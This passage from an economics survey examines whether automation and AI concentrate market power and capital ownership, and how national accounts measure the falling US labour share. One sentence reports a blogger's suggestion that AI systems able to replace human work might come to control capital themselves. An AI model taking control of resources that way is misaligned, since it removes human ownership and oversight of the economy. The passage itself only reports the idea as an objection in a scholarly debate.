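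The large firms' lead is temporary in this model. New firms start with the average level of automation, and existing firms automate more when their productivity improves. If capital prices stop falling, all firms eventually automate the same tasks, and only their original differences in productivity remain. A steady supply of newly automatable tasks could keep large firms ahead for much longer, because each new task starts the process again.

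Hubmer and Restrepo also compare automation with another possible cause of concentration. In a second version of the model, larger firms charge higher markups, and each firm can reach more customers than before, for example by selling online. Customers then have more firms to choose from. This tougher competition makes every firm lower its markup and shifts sales to the most productive firms, so concentration rises.

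In manufacturing, cheaper capital explains a little over half of the rise in concentration and all of the fall in the labour share. In retail, it still explains most of the fall in the labour share, but wider access to customers explains about 90% of the rise in concentration. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else affected either trend. Still, retail illustrates how automation could lower labour's share throughout an industry while something else made its largest firms larger.

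### When a better product is not enough

In Schumpeter's account, newcomers with better products displace dominant firms. *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder, 2019) examines how software can prevent this. Software is an intangible input, meaning one with no physical form. In the model, it reduces the labour needed for each extra unit of output but adds a fixed cost, which rises steeply as a firm saves more labour. In the version that De Ridder fits to data, cutting labour per unit to a quarter of its original level costs five times as much as cutting it to half.

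Firms also differ in how well they use software. Suppose an established firm that uses it well could break even at a price of £9, and a newcomer at £10. Customers will switch only if the newcomer's product is more than 11% better, because otherwise the established firm can offer better value by cutting its price. If improvements vary as De Ridder estimates they do in the United States, where they average 6%, only about one newcomer in six would succeed. The other improvements never reach the market, and later inventors cannot build on them.

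The advantage lasts because it is hard to copy. Firms usually tailor software to their own operations and rarely patent it, and using it well depends partly on good management. A rival that takes over a product can build on its quality but does not gain the previous producer's skill with software. Firms that use software well also earn more from each product, so they invest more in research and expand into other products. Productivity grows faster for about eight years as these firms spread through the economy, then slows as fewer new firms find it worthwhile to enter.

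This outcome depends on few firms having the skill. In the American version of the model, 7.9% of new firms can use software at a 26% lower cost than the others, and people lose the equivalent of 9% of their consumption. If half of new firms had the same advantage, people would gain the equivalent of 20%. If enough firms improved, the number of new firms would rise above its original level.

De Ridder chose the figure of 7.9% to help the model reproduce the decline in new firms since 1980, rather than by directly counting firms that are good with software, so that decline cannot also serve as evidence for the model. The model also explains about half of the rise in markups and about a third of the slowdown in productivity growth, neither of which he used to fit it.

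### Sunk costs that grow with the market

If the fixed cost stays the same, a growing market should eventually have room for more automated firms. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why this sometimes fails to happen. Sunk costs are those a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Spending on an advertising campaign is sunk, but a firm can recover most of the cost of a delivery van by selling it.

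Take a market where customers spend a total of S and each firm must sink F to enter. In a standard model in which N identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each one sells S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of that after running costs. Its profit before the sunk cost is therefore S/N². New firms enter until this profit only just covers F, which gives

**number of firms = √(S ÷ F)**

If F is £1 million, a £100 million market has room for ten firms, and a £400 million market has room for twenty. As the market grows, each firm's share shrinks towards zero.

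Now suppose that firms can attract customers by sinking more money into advertising, research or distribution. This spending is more worthwhile in a larger market because a better product wins more sales. Rivals have to match the spending or lose customers. If F rises to £4 million when the market grows to £400 million, there is still room for only ten firms. Sutton called such costs endogenous because they result from competition between firms and not from the technology alone. Concentration lasts if a firm that greatly outspends its rivals can win a substantial share of the market, however large the market becomes.

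That condition holds only in some industries. Berry and Waldfogel (2003), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, compared restaurants and daily newspapers across American cities. A restaurant improves mainly by spending more on each meal, and in larger cities each restaurant still had only a small share of the market. A newspaper improves by paying for more reporting, which costs the same however many copies it sells. Larger cities had better newspapers, but their markets did not split among many small papers.

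Supermarkets resemble newspapers in this respect. Ellickson studied 51 American markets where chains invested in distribution systems that let them stock more products in every store. He found that concentration stayed above a minimum level however large the market was. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* reports a similar pattern for supermarkets in Chile, but in retail trades where such spending was less likely, concentration was lower in larger markets.

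Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products, which customers buy without caring much who made them. It found that, for a given market size and cost of entry, products with a higher ratio of sunk to running costs had more producers. This is probably because a firm that cannot resell its plant will keep operating it as long as the price covers its running costs. Specialised robots with little resale value could keep smaller manufacturers in business in the same way.

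For automation, it therefore matters whether the fixed spending only makes a standard product cheaper or also improves it in a way that most customers want. The market can grow faster than the fixed cost in the first case, but in the second the cost may grow with the market, as it might for training AI models if most users insist on the most capable one.

### What keeps smaller firms in business

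A small firm can avoid the fixed cost of automating by renting the system. In the example with a fixed cost of £3 million, suppose a supplier pays for the system and charges producers £2 for each unit they make. Any producer can then automate at £9 a unit, so the one making 500,000 units saves £500,000 a year. The large firm would still do better with its own system, at £7.60 a unit. But if competition between suppliers reduced the fee to 50p, every producer could rent and make units for £7.50, and a producer's size would no longer affect its unit cost.

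The supplier now bears the fixed cost, and at 50p a unit it has to serve 6 million units to recover its £3 million. It therefore gains the economy of scale and may itself become dominant. The fee also has to depend on use, because a subscription that costs the same at any output still favours large users. For this reason De Ridder treats software subscriptions as fixed costs, though he notes that software companies increasingly charge periodic fees instead of selling permanent licences. A firm that rents a machine still has to pay to fit it into its factory, which for industrial robots can cost far more than the robots themselves.

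Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, similarly distinguish commodity AI, which any firm can buy, from proprietary AI. In their model, AI widens pay differences between firms if it is proprietary and firms share much of their profit with workers. This result concerns wages, not market shares, and they present it as a possible mechanism without claiming to know which case will prevail.

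Know-how can also spread in other ways. Engineers take it with them when they change jobs, and consultants who have automated one factory can automate the next more cheaply, which has the same effect as cutting the set-up cost from £3 million to £1 million. New firms may also save money by designing a plant around robots instead of rebuilding an old one. Potential entrants can limit what a dominant firm charges even if they never enter the market. In De Ridder's model, each product has a single producer, but that producer cannot charge more than the price at which the next-best firm could compete.

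Differences in customers' tastes also limit how many sales an automated firm can take from its rivals. Suppose two firms have equal sales, the same markup and running costs of £10 a unit, and one of them automates, lowering its cost to £7 and its price by 30%. If customers saw the products as identical, they would all switch to the cheaper one. Hubmer and Restrepo assume that in manufacturing a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 7.7%, which would leave the automated firm with about eleven times its rival's sales. If the figure were 3%, it would have about twice its rival's sales. But when customers are less willing to switch, every firm can also charge more. In this kind of model, prices are 1.15 times running cost when the figure is 7.7% and 1.5 times when it is 3%.

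In theory, therefore, large firms should gain first from automation where its fixed cost is high relative to most firms' output and firms cannot avoid that cost by renting the technology. Their lead becomes permanent only if something also stops other firms from catching up, such as software skills that few firms can acquire or spending on quality that rises with the size of the market. Even then, these models usually leave several firms in an industry, not one. But a temporary lead can last a long time. In Hubmer and Restrepo's model, the transition had already run for thirty years by 2012.

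## Models of ownership: whether capital income gathers in few hands

A firm's profits go to its owners, and who owns it over time depends on how fast different people's fortunes grow. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) centres on two of the forces that Meade listed: richer people save a larger part of their income, and they earn higher returns on what they own.

### How fortunes grow apart

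Piketty documented the second force among American university endowments. The largest endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to their better managers and wider choice of investments.

Modest differences in saving or returns add up over a lifetime. Suppose two people each own £1 million that earns 10% a year, and neither works. If one saves 80% of the return and the other 40%, their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year. After 50 years the first has £46.9 million, about 6.6 times the second's £7.1 million. If both save 80% but the second earns only 8%, the first ends up 2.1 times as rich.

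The standard objection is that returns will not stay at 10% if the rich keep accumulating, because more capital per worker lowers the return and raises wages. At a return of 5%, the first owner ends up only 2.6 times as rich as the second, and better-paid workers can start to build up savings of their own. If capital and labour are gross complements, capital's share of income also falls, so who owns the capital matters less for incomes. As a comparison, Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income.

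Piketty believed that capital had replaced labour easily enough for its share of income to rise as capital accumulated. His evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was scarcer in the mid-twentieth century but did not earn a larger share of income. Trammell and Patel reject this reading, citing Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income had moved in opposite directions.

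Taking the objection into account, the gap between the two owners grows more slowly, but even at 5% the one who saves more keeps pulling ahead until something breaks up the larger fortune.

### Automation and the return to wealth

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) built the model in *Uneven Growth* around such break-ups. Every household saves, and its fortune grows until a "dissipation shock" wipes it out, leaving the household with only its wages. The shock might be an heir who spends everything or a business that fails. In their calibration, the chance of a shock is 4.5% each year, so a fortune lasts 22 years on average.

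Call this chance p, and count the value of future wages as part of a household's wealth. In an economy that is neither growing nor shrinking, the growth of all this wealth has to replace the capital lost to shocks:

**growth rate of fortunes × (capital + value of future wages) = p × capital**

Dividing both sides by p and by total wealth shows that the growth rate of fortunes, divided by p, equals capital's share of income after depreciation. In the simplest version of the model, this ratio also measures how concentrated wealth is at the top, because a fortune becomes very large only if it grows fast relative to its chance of being lost. If automation raises capital's share after depreciation from 20% to 28%, fortunes that escape a shock grow by 1.26% a year instead of 0.9%, and more of them become very large.

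Automation makes fortunes grow faster by raising the return on capital. Firms want more capital, and households supply it only at a higher return, which reduces the share of the gain from automation that goes to workers. In one of the paper's examples, automation raises productivity by 2.5%, and capital starts with 34.5% of income. If the rental price of capital rises by 10%, owners receive an additional amount equal to almost 3.5% of output. This is more than the whole gain, so the average wage falls by a little over 1%. In the standard model with a single representative household, savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, so in the long run workers receive the entire gain.

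Moll and colleagues then calibrated a fuller version of the model to the United States, allowing only 6.6% of households to invest in risky business capital. They raised capital's share of income from 34.5% to 42.8%, matching its rise between 1980 and 2014, and compared the economy before the change with the economy after it had fully adjusted.

| Position in the income distribution | Change in income |
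|---|---|
| Below the middle | down 5% to 10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | roughly unchanged |
| Just inside the top 1% | up 20% |
| Top 0.1% | up 55% |

In the model, investors' returns exceed the level needed for their fortunes to keep pace with the economy, and this return gap rises from 4 to 5.2 percentage points. The tail index, a measure of inequality at the top, rises from 0.54 to 0.65, an increase equal to 70% to 75% of the one in the data. If top incomes followed the model's pattern exactly, the share of all income going to the top 0.1% would rise from about 4% to about 9%. Their actual share rose from 4% in 1980 to a peak of 12% in 2007.

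Meade's calculation, which holds ownership fixed, would explain very little of the extra inequality in the model. With the American distribution of 1980, each extra percentage point in capital's share of income adds only 0.07 points to the income share of the top 1%. Almost all the extra inequality comes from capital moving into fewer hands.

But the calibration assumes that automation caused the entire fall in labour's share. Higher markups or lower taxes on capital would affect the top of the distribution in the same way, so the result cannot separate the effect of automation from that of monopoly. The model also takes much longer to reach the new distribution than the United States did. It gives too small a role to high salaries, since capital income accounted for 30% to 70% of income growth at the very top, depending on the data source.

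Moll and colleagues found that the return gap had widened by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points since 1980, even though interest on safe assets fell. This supports the link between returns and inequality, but part of the increase reflects slower economic growth, which automation may not have caused.

### If machines could do all the work

Labour is still useful in that model, and shocks keep breaking up fortunes. In their essay of 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel argue that AI could remove both limits on concentration. They define "full automation" as a state in which capital is plentiful and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, and might even earn high wages. But robots would no longer need human labour, so the return on them would not fall much as they multiplied, and their owners' share of income would approach 100%. In that case, Piketty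 would be right about the future, though wrong about the past.

At that point, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of capital. Economists often summarise such distributions with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) reports that the bottom half of households hold less than 3% of wealth, the top tenth 59% and the top 0.1% alone 15%.

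Company shares are more concentrated still. These are the holdings of American households in 2023, as Trammell and Patel give them:

| Group by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

The Gini coefficient for these holdings is at least about 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually a modest home, which doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. So Trammell and Patel expect full automation to push income inequality well beyond today's wealth inequality, to a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

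Inequality would stay at that level if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel think it would keep rising, because some people will always save more and because the rich can buy into companies that others cannot. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They attribute this mainly to technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can afford to investigate such a company, while a small saver has to wait until it is listed, often after its fastest growth. If a few people came to own nearly everything, companies would have little reason to list.

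The 19% figure covers all closely held companies, though, including both old family firms and AI start-ups. Small savers also own parts of some private companies indirectly, through listed companies such as Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI.

Today a young person without an inheritance can build up wealth by saving from wages, and founders of new companies can overtake older fortunes. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, wages would matter little and AI systems could start the companies. A child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so rich families would have good reason to set up trusts that prevent heirs from spending the capital. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to belong eventually to the heirs of those who were richest at the start,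 saved most and took the right amount of risk. They apply similar reasoning to poor countries, which have caught up by combining imported machines with cheap labour and would no longer be able to do so.

The argument assumes that people will keep owning the machines and that governments will enforce their claims. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions but finds the assumptions implausible, because AI systems able to replace all human work might control the capital themselves, and a democracy facing such inequality would probably redistribute on a large scale.

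### A rising share and a share of 100%

Albrecht replied on 8 January 2026 that Trammell and Patel had skipped an intermediate possibility. Capital's share could rise from its historical 30% or 40% to 60% or 70% and then stop, because new machines would no longer earn enough to attract investment. He argues that labour's share could fall to zero only if one of two extreme conditions held.

The first is perfect substitution, which means that people have no comparative advantage in anything. Albrecht says that labour would then be worthless however much capital there was, but this goes too far in the simplest case. If one robot always does the work of one person, 100 million robots working alongside 100 million people earn half of the income. Labour's share falls to 10% only when there are 900 million robots, so even under perfect substitution it keeps falling only if capital keeps growing.

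The second condition is that capital grows for ever relative to labour. Investors need a return that covers both depreciation and what Albrecht calls impatience, the reward they want for postponing consumption. He suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it. With 3% for impatience, a new machine has to earn at least 33% of its price in a year. If the return falls below that level, accumulation stops and labour keeps some share. The rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for people also makes existing machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return that investors need.

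But obsolescence is a weaker brake than it appears from the 33% figure. Owners lose money on old machines because new ones are better or cheaper, which benefits the next investor. A robot that costs £100 has to earn £33 in its first year. If an equally good robot costs £75 the following year, it has to earn only £24.75. If prices keep falling at that rate, earnings per robot can fall by a quarter every year without making investment unprofitable. Owners' total income then depends on whether the number of robots grows fast enough to offset the fall in earnings per robot.

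The 100% endpoint also matters less for inequality than the dispute implies. The table illustrates this by applying Meade's formula to invented figures. It gives the richest 1%'s share of all income, assuming they always receive 8% of wages.

| Capital's share of income | If they own 30% of capital | If they own 60% of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 29% |
| 70% | 23% | 44% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

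Doubling their ownership while capital's share stays at 40% raises their income almost as much as if wages disappeared completely. Albrecht's argument makes the bottom row unlikely, but it is little help in determining which column applies, because he deliberately uses the split between capital and labour as a stand-in for inequality.

### What would stay scarce

Trammell took up the strongest case for labour himself in March 2026. People may want some things precisely because a person provides them, such as a concert or a football match, and the supply of people grows slowly. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives an example in which a consumer's satisfaction depends on K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services:

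**satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))**

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But satisfaction from them levels off, so their price eventually falls faster than their quantity grows. With one unit of human services available, the consumer spends 88% of their budget on machine-made goods if there are 2 units of them, 48% if there are 5, and about 1% if there are 10. As the quantity of machine-made goods grows, labour's share of income therefore approaches 100%, even though machines make almost everything.

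Trammell doubts that people will ever have enough machine-made goods and spend the rest of their income on human work, mainly because inventors keep creating new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, but later generations bought cars and telephones. Time also limits demand for human performances, since people could spend those hours on machine-made entertainment that may be better. Some people may never have enough capital, because they want to fund philanthropy, live longer or own more than their rivals.

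In a discussion that Patel hosted later in 2026, the economist Alex Imas was more hopeful about human services. He expects them to include many ordinary jobs, such as a doctor who leaves the paperwork to AI but still explains the diagnosis in person. In an experiment he described, people paid much more for a unique art print by a human artist than for one made by AI. When they learned that there would be 500 copies, they paid far less for the human print but the same for the AI print. The experiment suggests that people value a personal connection, but that mass production can destroy much of that value. Imas stressed that nobody has the data on consumer demand needed to settle the matter.

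Albrecht notes that a shortage of land or energy could lower the return on new machines and so stop accumulation. That would limit the fortunes of robot owners, but it would not necessarily help workers. If robots compete with people for work and with each other for sites and electricity, income moves from the owners of robots to the owners of land and power stations, who also own capital in the broad sense used here. Trammell and Patel put the current share of the world's income going to natural resources at about 5%, so this shift may be far off.

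How high the capital share goes therefore depends on whether people keep finding valuable uses for additional machines or spend more of their money on things that only other people can provide.

### Whether large fortunes last

The dispute about ownership also depends on whether the largest fortunes will keep outgrowing the rest for generations. If they do, ownership can become highly concentrated even while most income still comes from work. Otherwise, inequality need not rise steadily, even in an economy without wages.

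In the example of the two savers, the first is 3.1 times as rich as the second after 30 years. If the first then divides the fortune among three children and the second leaves everything to one child, all four heirs are about equally rich. Large fortunes have also disappeared in other ways. In the 2026 discussion, Imas pointed out that industrialists have often spent their money on libraries and luxuries, and Patel pointed out that their heirs tended to manage money badly. Before index funds, which hold shares in a whole market, even a careful family could miss the few companies that produced most of the growth.

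Trammell answered that some people already prefer accumulating wealth to spending it, and that only such losses have kept them from taking over the economy. Longer lives, stricter trusts and AI investment managers could all make losses rarer. This is possible, but it depends on families, law and politics as much as on machines. In the simplest version of Moll and colleagues' model, halving the chance of a shock would not by itself make wealth more concentrated, because the return on wealth would fall as households accumulated more. Under full automation, the return might fall much less.

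Differences in returns matter as much as spending. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) gave simulated households persistently different returns, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Even with some turnover through death, the richest 1% ended up with about 24% of wealth. The spread of returns affected the distribution more than how people avoided taxes did.

Trammell's view here has shifted somewhat since the December essay. He said in the discussion that private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He also guessed that investing in the whole market would keep getting easier, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares before long. If small savers can earn the same return as billionaires, one of the two forces behind Piketty's spiral largely disappears, though the difference in saving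 remains.

Pension funds can narrow the gap in returns, because a fund that invests for a million people can pay for research that none of them could afford alone. They do less to narrow the gap in ownership, because people with low wages have small pensions. A public fund that paid every citizen the same dividend would do more. If such a fund held 20% of all the shares in the table above and everyone's private holdings shrank in proportion, the poorest half would receive 10.8% of dividends instead of 1%, and the richest 1% would receive 43% instead of 54%. These figures leave out how the state would pay for the shares.

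A national fund or pension scheme helps only if it owns the companies that gain, and many of these may be abroad. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that pays foreign firms for AI, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of its capital. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, also emphasises how much of the profit from automation reaches domestic households. In his adverse scenario little of it does, and automation lowers both consumption and the amount of capital. Both rise in his favourable scenario, but the two scenarios also differ in productivity, retraining and how fast old equipment becomes obsolete, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of ownership.

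## National accounts: the labour share and the profit share

Models can show what automation might do to the labour share, but economists use the national accounts to find out whether the share has fallen and what kind of capital income replaced it. In these accounts, government statisticians add up an economy's output and the incomes people earn from producing it.

The fall in the labour share has been large in the United States. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives the official labour share for nonfarm businesses as 66.2% in the last quarter of 1960, 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter. These businesses produce roughly three-quarters of the country's output of about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth about $250 billion a year.

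### Why the published figures differ

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they receive less than half. This share and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share measure different things, so the three-point gap between them is not evidence of a further fall over the summer. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, while the Bureau's measure excludes government, non-profit institutions and households, including owner-occupied housing. The Bureau also adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work, which the 49.6% omits.

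Estimates of the profit share vary even more, mainly because people divide profits by different totals. The Wall Street Journal commentator Greg Ip put corporate profits at 12.1% of gross domestic income in the first quarter, according to *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (WSWS, 2026). *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports 14.9% of gross domestic product in the second quarter. The Marxist economist Michael Roberts gives 19.4% of national income in *Labour's share* (2026).

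| Figure for 2026 | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 52.8% (second quarter) | Pay, including an estimate for the self-employed | Output of business outside farming |
| 49.6% (third quarter) | Employees' pay | Gross domestic income |
| 12.1% (first quarter) | Corporate profits | Gross domestic income |
| 14.9% (second quarter) | Corporate profits | Gross domestic product |
| 19.4% | Corporate profits | National income |

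Gross domestic product and gross domestic income are equal in principle, but national income is smaller because it excludes depreciation, which is about a sixth of American output. Profits of 14.9% of gross domestic product are therefore about 18% of national income. The remaining difference probably arises because the writers define profit differently, for example by including or excluding earnings from abroad. The 12.1% figure is from a quarter earlier, but that explains at most part of the gap. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies grew at an annual rate of 43% in the second quarter, or about 9% in three months. At that pace, allowing for higher prices, a 12.1% share would have risen to only about 13%.

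The capital share as a whole, meaning what is left after the labour share, was 47.2% in the Bureau's series. It is broader than any of these percentages because it also includes depreciation, interest, rent and the capital income of unincorporated businesses.

Revisions also cause confusion. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second-quarter labour share at 52.9%, then lowered it to 52.8% in September. Later changes seem to have been larger. The September release shows labour costs per unit of business output rising by 1.4% over the year and prices by 4.7%, which implies that the labour share fell by about 3% (about 1.6 percentage points, from a share of 54%). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), updated in November, shows a fall of only 1.8% over the same year. This series excludes farming, but farming is too small to account for the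 difference. In the third quarter, the labour share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier. Revisions of this size are much too small to erase the long decline, but they are a good reason not to read much into a single quarter.

### Pay that looks like profit

A self-employed plumber's income comes from her work, her van and her tools together, so statisticians have to decide how much of it to count as pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour for their work as employees in the same sector. If employees average $45 an hour, a self-employed lawyer who makes $300 an hour is counted as earning $45 from work and $255 from capital, while a street trader who makes $12 is counted as earning $45 from work and losing $33 on capital. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall in the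 published labour share over the previous quarter-century to this method.

The assumption doesn't cover owners who have incorporated. Suppose a surgeon's company earns $1 million before paying her. She can save payroll tax by taking $300,000 as salary and $700,000 as profit, and the national accounts then count the $700,000 as corporate profits. American owners have had more opportunity to do this since a 1986 tax reform encouraged businesses to adopt legal forms whose profits are reported directly on the owner's personal tax return.

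Smith, Yagan and colleagues used tax records to estimate how much of this profit is pay for the owners' work. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), they found that a typical firm's profit fell by about three-quarters after its owner died prematurely or retired, so most of the profit had depended on the owner. Some of that loss might reflect the owner's relationships with customers, which are more like an asset than labour. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), they estimated that labour income recorded as profit explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017.

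This correction weakens the claim that machines have taken income from people. It weakens the claim that income has become more unequal much less, because the surgeon is rich whether her $700,000 counts as profit or pay.

### Depreciation, housing and software

Depreciation is part of the capital share, but owners cannot spend it without running down their capital. Suppose pay is £63.50 out of every £100 of value added and depreciation is £10. Firms then switch to computers, which wear out or become obsolete sooner than their old equipment, so depreciation rises to £15 and pay falls to £60. Labour's share of value added falls by 3.5 points, but its share of what remains after depreciation stays at about 71% (63.5/90 before and 60/85 after). Owners are no better off relative to workers, because the extra money goes on replacing equipment.

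The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, finds that labour received about 69% of income after depreciation in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in 2026. It concludes that the current share is not unprecedented. Roberts replies that 68.3% is the lowest figure since 1948. Both are right about the numbers. Labour's share has fallen almost seven points since the 1970s but has changed very little since the 1940s. The share before depreciation is more useful for studying how firms produce, because replacing machines is a real cost of using them. The share after depreciation is better for comparing what workers and owners can consume or save.

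Matthew Rognlie found a similar pattern across the G7 economies in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015). Capital's share after depreciation fell until the 1970s and then rose by about as much. It ended somewhat higher than in 1948, but the whole increase came from housing. When people live in a home they own, statisticians count the rent it would fetch as part of national output, and almost none of that rent pays for work. Expensive housing can therefore raise the capital share even if firms install no new machines.

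Rognlie's result is a strong objection to using the long history of the capital share as evidence of automation. But it doesn't explain the record low of 52.8%, because that series leaves out owner-occupied homes. His data also end before the most recent declines.

American statisticians used to treat a company's spending on software like its spending on electricity, as a cost to subtract before calculating value added. Since 1999 they have treated it as investment, and in 2013 they extended this to research and to original works such as films. Suppose a firm has £100 left after paying for materials, spends £5 of it on software and pays its workers £60. The old rule puts its value added at £95 and its labour share at 63%, while the new rule puts them at £100 and 60%, although nothing about the firm has changed. The gap between the two measures widens as companies spend more on software and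 research.

Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this accounting change explains the entire fall in the American labour share in their data. The fall can still be real, because a program that a company uses for five years is capital in the same sense as a lathe, and it may well do work that clerks used to do. However, the new rule assigns all the extra income to capital, and some of it may go to programmers and founders who accepted shares in place of higher salaries.

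These corrections cannot simply be added together, because they concern different periods and parts of the economy and partly overlap. Attributing a third of the decline to the self-employed, a third to incorporated owners and all of it to software would account for more than one and a half times the actual decline. In a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the way statisticians assign income to labour and capital explains part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for it.

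### How economists infer pure profit

The accounts do not contain a line for pure profit. Corporate profit includes the normal return that shareholders require, so economists have to estimate that return and subtract it:

**pure profit = value added − pay − depreciation − (required return × capital)**

Suppose a firm has capital of 250 and value added of 100, of which 60 goes to pay and 15 to depreciation. The remaining 25 is a 10% return on capital. If investors require 5%, the normal return is 12.5 and the other 12.5 is pure profit. If they require 8%, the normal return is 20 and pure profit is 5.

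The answer also depends on whether all the capital is counted. Suppose the firm owns designs and customer lists worth another 100 that statisticians have missed, and spends just enough each year to maintain them. Counting this spending as investment raises value added and depreciation by the same amount, so the 25 doesn't change, but it now has to cover the return on 350 of capital.

| Required return | Pure profit if capital is 250 | Pure profit if capital is 350 |
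|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 8% | 5 | −3 |
| 10% | 0 | −10 |

Nobody can observe the required return directly, so in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) Simcha Barkai estimated it for American non-financial companies from market data such as corporate bond yields. He found that between 1984 and 2014 labour's share fell by almost 7 percentage points, the share needed for depreciation and the normal return fell by about 7 points, and the share going to pure profit rose by more than 13 points. If firms had simply replaced workers with machines, the cost of capital should have taken a larger share of income, so Barkai concluded that competition had weakened.

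Barkai's result depends heavily on falling interest rates. In the example, if the required return drops from 8% to 5% and nothing else changes, pure profit rises from 5 to 12.5. He would say that this rise needs explaining, because in a competitive market cheaper capital should lead firms to expand until their earnings fall too. But the calculation works only if the return companies had to offer investors fell as much as bond yields.

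Karabarbounis and Neiman doubt that it did. In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019), they call the output left after subtracting pay and the estimated cost of capital "factorless income", because the data do not assign it to either factor of production. They extended the calculation back to the 1960s and found that if all of this income is pure profit, profits move almost exactly opposite to real interest rates. Pure profit would have risen since the early 1980s but remained lower than in the 1960s and 1970s. American firms would have had great market power in 1965, lost most of it when interest rates soared, and then slowly regained it. This seems unlikely, and it suggests that the later rise looks larger because Barkai starts his series when real interest rates were exceptionally high.

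Karabarbounis and Neiman also considered capital that statisticians have missed. It could plausibly account for all the factorless income of recent decades, but in the 1960s it would have had to make up more than half of all capital. They prefer a third explanation, that the true cost of capital did not follow bond yields. If, say, the safe interest rate fell from 6% to 2% while the extra return investors wanted for risk rose from 2% to 6%, companies would have needed to earn 8% throughout, and pure profit in the example would have stayed at 5. They acknowledge that the change in the gap between the cost of capital and bond yields still needs to be explained.

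Their criticism makes the size of Barkai's increase unreliable, but it doesn't show that market power stayed the same. Farhi and Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, found that more market power, more unmeasured intangible capital and a higher price of risk all played a role.

The return companies earn is easier to measure than the return investors require. Phillips quotes a note by the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital at American non-financial companies was above its historical norm in early 2026, after rising around the pandemic. If firms had only bought more machines of the same kind, the return should have fallen. Automation can raise it by increasing the demand for capital, as in Moll and colleagues' model. Market power can also raise it, as can software that is missing from the measured capital stock.

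### Other rich countries

If new machines alone had lowered the American labour share, it should also have fallen in other rich countries, since their firms can buy the same machines. After correcting for differences in national accounts, *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) found a clear fall in the United States but a fairly stable labour share in most other major economies. Karabarbounis and Neiman had earlier found a worldwide decline, which seems to support the machine explanation, but the corporate sector covers different things in different countries. The American accounts exclude the self-employed and most housing from it, while many other countries include large amounts of both.

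This is hard to attribute mainly to industrial robots, because factories in Germany and Japan use more of them per worker than American factories do. An explanation based on software, or on automation combined with American institutions, fits better.

Dao, Das and colleagues (2017) found a larger role for technology elsewhere. In the International Monetary Fund study *Why Is Labor Receiving a Smaller Share of Global Income?*, they attributed about half of the decline in the labour share in advanced economies to technical progress and to how many routine jobs each country had that could be automated. They used a broader measure of the labour share than Gutiérrez and Piton, so the disagreement is partly about how far the share fell.

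### Trade, unions and market power

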